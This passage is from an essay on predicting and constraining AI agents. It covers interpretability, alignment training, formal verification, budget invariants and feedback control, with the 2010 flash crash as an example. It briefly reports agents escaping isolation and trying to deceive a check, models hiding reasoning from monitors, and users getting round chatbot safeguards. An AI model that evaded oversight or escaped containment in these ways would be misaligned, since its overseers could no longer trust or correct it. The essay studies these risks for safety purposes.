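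This is a good argument that a sudden rise in scores need not reflect a sudden change inside the model. The rise still matters, because a user who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from nine correct digits out of ten. A forecaster needs a measure that improves smoothly and a reliable way to convert it into the result that matters. The formula *p*¹⁰ provides that conversion in the simple example, but real tasks seldom have one. On a multiple-choice test, for instance, the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, which may rise along with the probability of the right one.

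In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho examined published attempts to predict task scores from loss. The scores followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Developers still track loss more confidently than any other quantity. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026), OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to measure progress. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A forecast that perplexity will fall to seven does not show which new tasks the model will be able to do.

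### What developers can learn from the inside

The developer of a language model has all of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. If the developer also has the prompt and the details of the arithmetic, they can reproduce any reply by running the model, but only for one prompt at a time. To predict replies to prompts that nobody has run, the developer needs a shorter description of how the model works, which interpretability researchers try to find.

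Researchers first looked for single neurons that stand for single concepts. A neuron is one of the model's small computing units, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how this search failed and how researchers turned in 2023 to combinations of neurons, which they called features. One feature in a small model seemed to stand for God. By 2024 and 2025, this approach had also disappointed many of them. Different teams found different features in the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean God might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. In practical tasks such as lie detection, features generally did no better than simpler methods.

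Two leading teams have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's team had aimed to break models into understandable parts and explain how these produce behaviour, but a complete account proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety within about 18 months.

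Translating a model's internal activity into words has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two language models together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Leaving out too much makes the reconstruction poor, so training favours informative descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts these descriptions with the output of earlier tools, which was itself hard to interpret. But a description can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate, because the two models could come to use some words with meanings of their own. Lindsey's team already uses such tools in monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be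 the main safeguard.

Tools for reading a model's activations matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Someone who reads only the written reasoning may miss a plan that is visible in the activations. Reading the activations helps forecast what the model is about to do, which is useful for stopping it, but the forecast covers a much shorter period than one made before release.

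Some researchers are still trying to explain the individual parts of AI models. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that neurons are much easier to understand than people had thought. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed arbitrary. Cammarata found that it also responded to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell, and concluded that it detects pointed objects. In a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, about 70 per cent had one main meaning. In 2023 he had been able to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons.

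Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* gives an even higher preliminary estimate of roughly 90 per cent for the newer model Qwen3-32B, but notes that these figures do not measure the same thing as the original 1.7 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes the more basic objection that knowing some of what a neuron does is not a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a harmful plan when it fires together with a neuron for something harmless, such as socks. To predict behaviour, researchers have to understand the combinations that matter as well as the individual neurons.

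### When alignment training carries over

Developers also try to make a model predictable by training it to behave well. This training can cover only some of the situations the model will meet, so predicting its behaviour in other situations depends on whether the training carries over.

Experiments at Anthropic show that training a model on one task sometimes improves its behaviour on a different one. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell almost to zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

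Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but it did not improve the models' behaviour in separate audits. A forecaster who saw only the score might have expected both kinds of training to work equally well. The medical AI poses the same problem, because two systems can behave alike in every tested situation and differently in a new one. To find out whether training has carried over, a developer has to test the model in situations unlike those it trained on.

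Lindsey gave a less encouraging assessment seven months later, saying that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey lists predicting how training will shape a model's later behaviour among the current needs that interpretability should serve. Developers can show in particular experiments that some kinds of training carry over better than others, but they do not yet have a general rule for predicting how far a given kind will carry over in a new model.

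## Preventing outcomes without predicting behaviour

A developer who cannot predict what a group of agents will do may still be able to make a particular outcome impossible. This requires showing that no possible trajectory of the system leads to that outcome, which can be done without knowing which trajectory the system will follow. One short argument can sometimes cover every trajectory, as it does for the three-agent ring that never settles. Designers can build a system so that such an argument exists.

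### A budget that nobody can exceed

Suppose any number of agents, human or artificial, spend from one account with a budget of *B* pounds. The account handles payment requests one at a time. It adds the amount requested to the total already spent, refuses the payment if the sum would be more than *B*, and otherwise pays and records the new total. A proof by induction shows that the total never exceeds *B*:

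1. Before the first request the total is 0, which is not more than *B*.
2. Suppose the total is *S*, which is at most *B*, and an agent requests an amount *a*. If *S* + *a* is more than *B*, the account refuses and the total stays at *S*. Otherwise the total becomes *S* + *a*, which is at most *B*.
3. The claim is true at the start and every request leaves it true, so it is true after any number of requests.

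The proof requires no assumptions about the agents, which may behave chaotically, learn from one another, conspire, or be far more intelligent than the designer. It does not show who will spend the money or whether any will be left by noon. Wolpert's limits on control do not apply here, because they concern devices that must also correctly report the outcome they force.

The proof assumes that the account finishes one request before it starts the next. Suppose *B* is 100, the agents have spent 90, and two requests for 10 arrive together. If the account checks both before paying either, each passes because 90 + 10 does not exceed 100, and the total reaches 110. To handle requests in parallel, the account could reserve the money as it approves each payment and keep the sum of spent and reserved money at or below *B*.

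The guarantee also fails if an agent can pay by another route, such as a credit card that the account does not control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got round their isolation in a similar way. The check may also be faulty. For example, if it records a refund before the money arrives, the recorded total will be too low. Even a working check prevents only overspending. An agent could stay within the budget and still pay £5 for stolen passwords, or use up all the money in the first minute and leave the other agents with none.

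### Safety and liveness

In the one-at-a-time account, "the total spent is at most *B*" is an invariant because it holds at the start and no request can break it. In the parallel account, that property alone is too weak for the induction. If *B* is 100, the agents have spent 90, and another 20 is reserved for approved payments, the total spent is still within the budget, but those payments will take it to 110. The designer has to find a stronger property that every step preserves, such as "spent plus reserved is at most *B*", which is often the hardest part of a proof.

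Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction precise by treating a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the system halts. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a point after which no continuation could satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued so that the whole run satisfies it.

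"The total never exceeds *B*" is a safety property, because an overspend happens at an identifiable moment and nothing later can change the fact that it happened. "The account eventually answers every request" is a liveness property, because an answer might still come however long an agent has waited, so no finite record can refute the claim. Adding a one-hour deadline makes it a safety property, because a request still unanswered after an hour is an identifiable violation.

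Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in "the account stays frozen until an auditor approves it, and the approval eventually comes", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Safety proofs use invariants, while liveness proofs typically use a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of requests ahead in a queue.

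A designer who proves only safety may end up with a useless system, such as an account that never overspends because it refuses every payment. In *Liveness*, Leslie Lamport gives the example of programs that must never use a shared resource at the same time. They meet this requirement if none of them ever uses the resource.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system's design meets a precisely stated requirement, usually with software that checks every step of the proof.

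Rice's theorem rules out an automatic method for deciding, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) infers that no guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. But a guardrail may not have to assess programs. The shared account checks only payments, and it can do so correctly without analysing the agents that request them.

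The best-known verified program is probably seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers estimated that the first version took 20 person-years and more than 200,000 lines of proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann reports that a US military project later used seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and that they withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Ammann adds that the method has remained rare because the effort of proof has grown steeply with the size of the system.

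### Combining guarantees

Proofs about individual agents may not protect a group, as with the 1,000 trading agents that each kept to a sales limit. When agents respond to one another, the harm can also grow over time. Suppose two shops use pricing programs. Each day, program A sets its price 20 per cent above B's last price, and then B matches A. Their designers can prove that A never charges more than 20 per cent above B's last price and that B never charges more than A. Both guarantees hold every day, yet after 25 days the price is about 95 times the starting price.

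The designers can limit the price if each team states what it assumes about the other's program. Suppose A now sets its price halfway between B's last price and £100, while B still matches A. A's designers can prove that if B's last price was at most £100, A's next price will be at most £100. B's designers can prove the same about B's response to A. If B's first price is £20, A charges £60, B matches it, A charges £80, and so on. By induction, neither price ever exceeds £100. Neither team could guarantee this alone, because its program's price depends on a rival that might charge anything, but neither needs to read the other's code.

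Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. It works here because each guarantee depends only on an earlier price. It would not work if Anna promised to pay once Ben had paid, and Ben promised to pay once Anna had paid. Both would keep their word if neither ever paid, so the two promises together do not guarantee that anyone will pay.

The guarantee also no longer holds if an assumption becomes false. If A starts following a third shop that charges £1,000, A will charge £550. New agents can join an open system at any time, so someone has to enforce the assumptions or check them while the system runs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists building systems from smaller verified components, starting with the hardware, as a research priority.

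### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending such proofs to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

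In the budget example, the world model is that money leaves only through the account, the specification is that the total stays at or below *B*, and the induction serves as the verifier. Like the filter that Melo and colleagues proposed, the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so nobody has to understand the AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A deeper theory of engineering later helped to reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. On their 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, automated attempts to provoke failures using only the AI's inputs and outputs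 reach level 4, and a proven limit on the probability of failure reaches level 9.

The world model can give a set of things people might do, rather than predict which of them they will do, and the verifier then checks the specification against the whole set. A self-driving car's model might allow a pedestrian at the kerb either to wait or to step out, and the car would have to be able to stop in both cases. The guarantee holds as long as the pedestrian's actual behaviour is in the set. A larger set makes this more likely but leaves the car fewer permitted actions, and if the set included a pedestrian appearing anywhere at any moment, the car could never move.

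### Whether the world can be modelled

Critics object that a proof applies only to a mathematical description, and that nobody can describe the physical world well enough to prove the guarantees that matter most. Engineers used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the design was free of certain errors, not that the rover would land safely. A proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of its effects on the human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

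A perfect theory of physics would not be enough either, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. A buyer also has to know that the machine they have matches the one in the proof. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) calls this kind of difficulty the "world-spec gap". For example, if the proof for a verified chip did not cover power use, an attacker may learn a secret key by measuring how much power the chip uses. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim".

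Specifying harm may be as hard as modelling the world. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A designer can substitute something measurable, but a capable AI may then find actions that score well and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not merely practical. Yu (2026) adds in *Towards Safe World Models* that an accurate world model is not enough to make a system safe, because the system can also make errors when it evaluates its options or carries out an action.

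Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, that is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. A 99 per cent guarantee over a million steps would require an error rate of about one in 100 million. The formula is sound, but it requires a reliable upper limit on ε, which is hard to establish for situations nobody has observed. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which AI systems learned world models with measurable error, but that error may be larger in new conditions than in those where it was measured.

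Their other replies vary in strength. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit, so that outsiders can challenge them. This is a real advantage. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. That does not follow, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to harm, while a proof of safety has to cover every route.

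A narrower aim can be much easier to specify. A requirement that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make any sequence on a fixed list is clearer than a requirement that it cannot make "harmful DNA". Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working after a set time. Sometimes the whole system is easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can state exactly what it means to recognise one in every image.

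### What people had built by 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme in 2024 to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann, who also contributed to the 2024 proposal, later took over. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

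Ammann wrote in May 2026 that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. According to ARIA's programme page, also called *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These range from work on containing AI agents to work on the code on millions of Android devices. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids as the most likely first demonstration.

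The plan changed because of politics and the pace of AI, so the change does not show that the original proposal was unworkable. But it leaves the proposal largely untested in the physical world, where the critics' objections are strongest. Descriptions of software match reality more closely, and AI has already made proofs easier to produce. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* reported in late 2025 that language models given a formal specification could write code with a valid proof in 27 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the programming language. These figures are now about a year old.

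Some researchers hope to replace parts of a neural network with ordinary code that they can verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool turned what the network had learned into a short program, and the researchers proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. Doing the same for a network that writes emails is much harder, because nobody has an exact definition of a correct email.

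### Correcting instead of predicting

Feedback can keep a system within limits even when nobody can predict its behaviour or prove anything about it. A controller measures the result, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. For example, a thermostat can keep a room warm without predicting who will open a window, as long as it detects the change in temperature and responds before the room gets too cold.

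Suppose a fault in a payment system causes losses that double every minute. Staff notice when the losses reach £1,000, and the company will fail if they reach £1 million. The formula for the prediction horizon gives the staff about ten minutes to respond. Feedback can keep working beyond that horizon because the controller keeps measuring. A pilot who checks the course every minute can correct each error after about a minute of growth, rather than letting it grow for a month as it would in a month-long weather forecast.

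### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply within minutes and then largely recovered. Investigators from two US regulators traced the fall to a large investor's sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that set its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The same investor had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts with methods that also considered price and time.

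High volume is normally a sign of plenty of buyers. But high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly back and forth, which the investigators called "hot-potato" trading. This raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the selling program sold faster in response. For instance, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next, and if the volume rose to 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000. This is also feedback, but it enlarges a disturbance instead of correcting it. An analyst who studied only the selling program could not have known how much volume the other programs would create.

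According to investigators' figures quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 p.m., when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through (IFM, 2011). Selling pressure then eased, more buyers came in, and the price steadied and began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program kept running until 2:51 as the market rose.

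The safeguard only had to detect that orders already in the system were about to push the price too far, without identifying the seller or predicting how the other programs would react. The timing of the recovery is strong evidence that the pause helped, though one episode cannot prove that the price would have kept falling without it.

The pause in E-Mini trading did not prevent a second crisis, which was beginning in individual shares at about the same time. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price was moving sharply, but other exchanges had no such rule. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' hypothesis that this difference made matters worse. A slowdown may calm prices when all trading takes place on one exchange, but by 2010 much of the trading took place elsewhere. As with the pricing programs, a rule that makes sense for one part of a system may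 not protect the whole system.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore applied its next safeguard to every exchange. Under rules approved in June 2010, trading in a share stopped across the country for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Investment Executive reported that the rules began as a six-month trial for shares in the S&P 500. From 2013, they were replaced by price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price before they happen. The bands work like the check on the shared budget, but they limit each trade, not how far the price can move over a day.

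### When feedback fails

Late information can turn a correction into a new disturbance. Suppose a room has been one degree too warm for some time, and each minute a controller changes the temperature by the full error it reads. With current readings, it removes the error in one minute. With readings one minute old, it keeps cooling after the room has reached the right temperature, and the room swings endlessly between one degree too warm and one degree too cold. With readings two minutes old, the swings grow, from two degrees too cold to four too warm to seven too cold. Even with these old readings, the controller could bring the room to the right temperature by correcting only a quarter of the error each minute, but it would take longer.

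A pause may also be too short for people to find out what is happening. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well, but warned that it might not be long enough after a major news event. Stopping is not always safe either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off a self-driving car's controller on the road, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can stop it.

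Feedback cannot undo irreversible harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, detecting the deletion a second later will not bring them back. The designer has to prevent such actions or limit the damage they can do before anyone responds. For example, a company whose staff need an hour to investigate an alarm could cap payments from its account at £1,000 a minute. It would lose at most £60,000 in that hour, however fast its agents tried to spend.

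Agents may also adapt to the response. A trader who expects trading to stop after a 10 per cent fall has a reason to sell after a 9 per cent fall, which could push the price low enough to stop trading. An AI agent that knows what a monitor detects may avoid those signs without giving up the harmful plan, much as OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tried to deceive the check they expected. The budget limit does not have this weakness as long as every payment goes through a working check, because the proof covers agents that know the rule and try to get round it.
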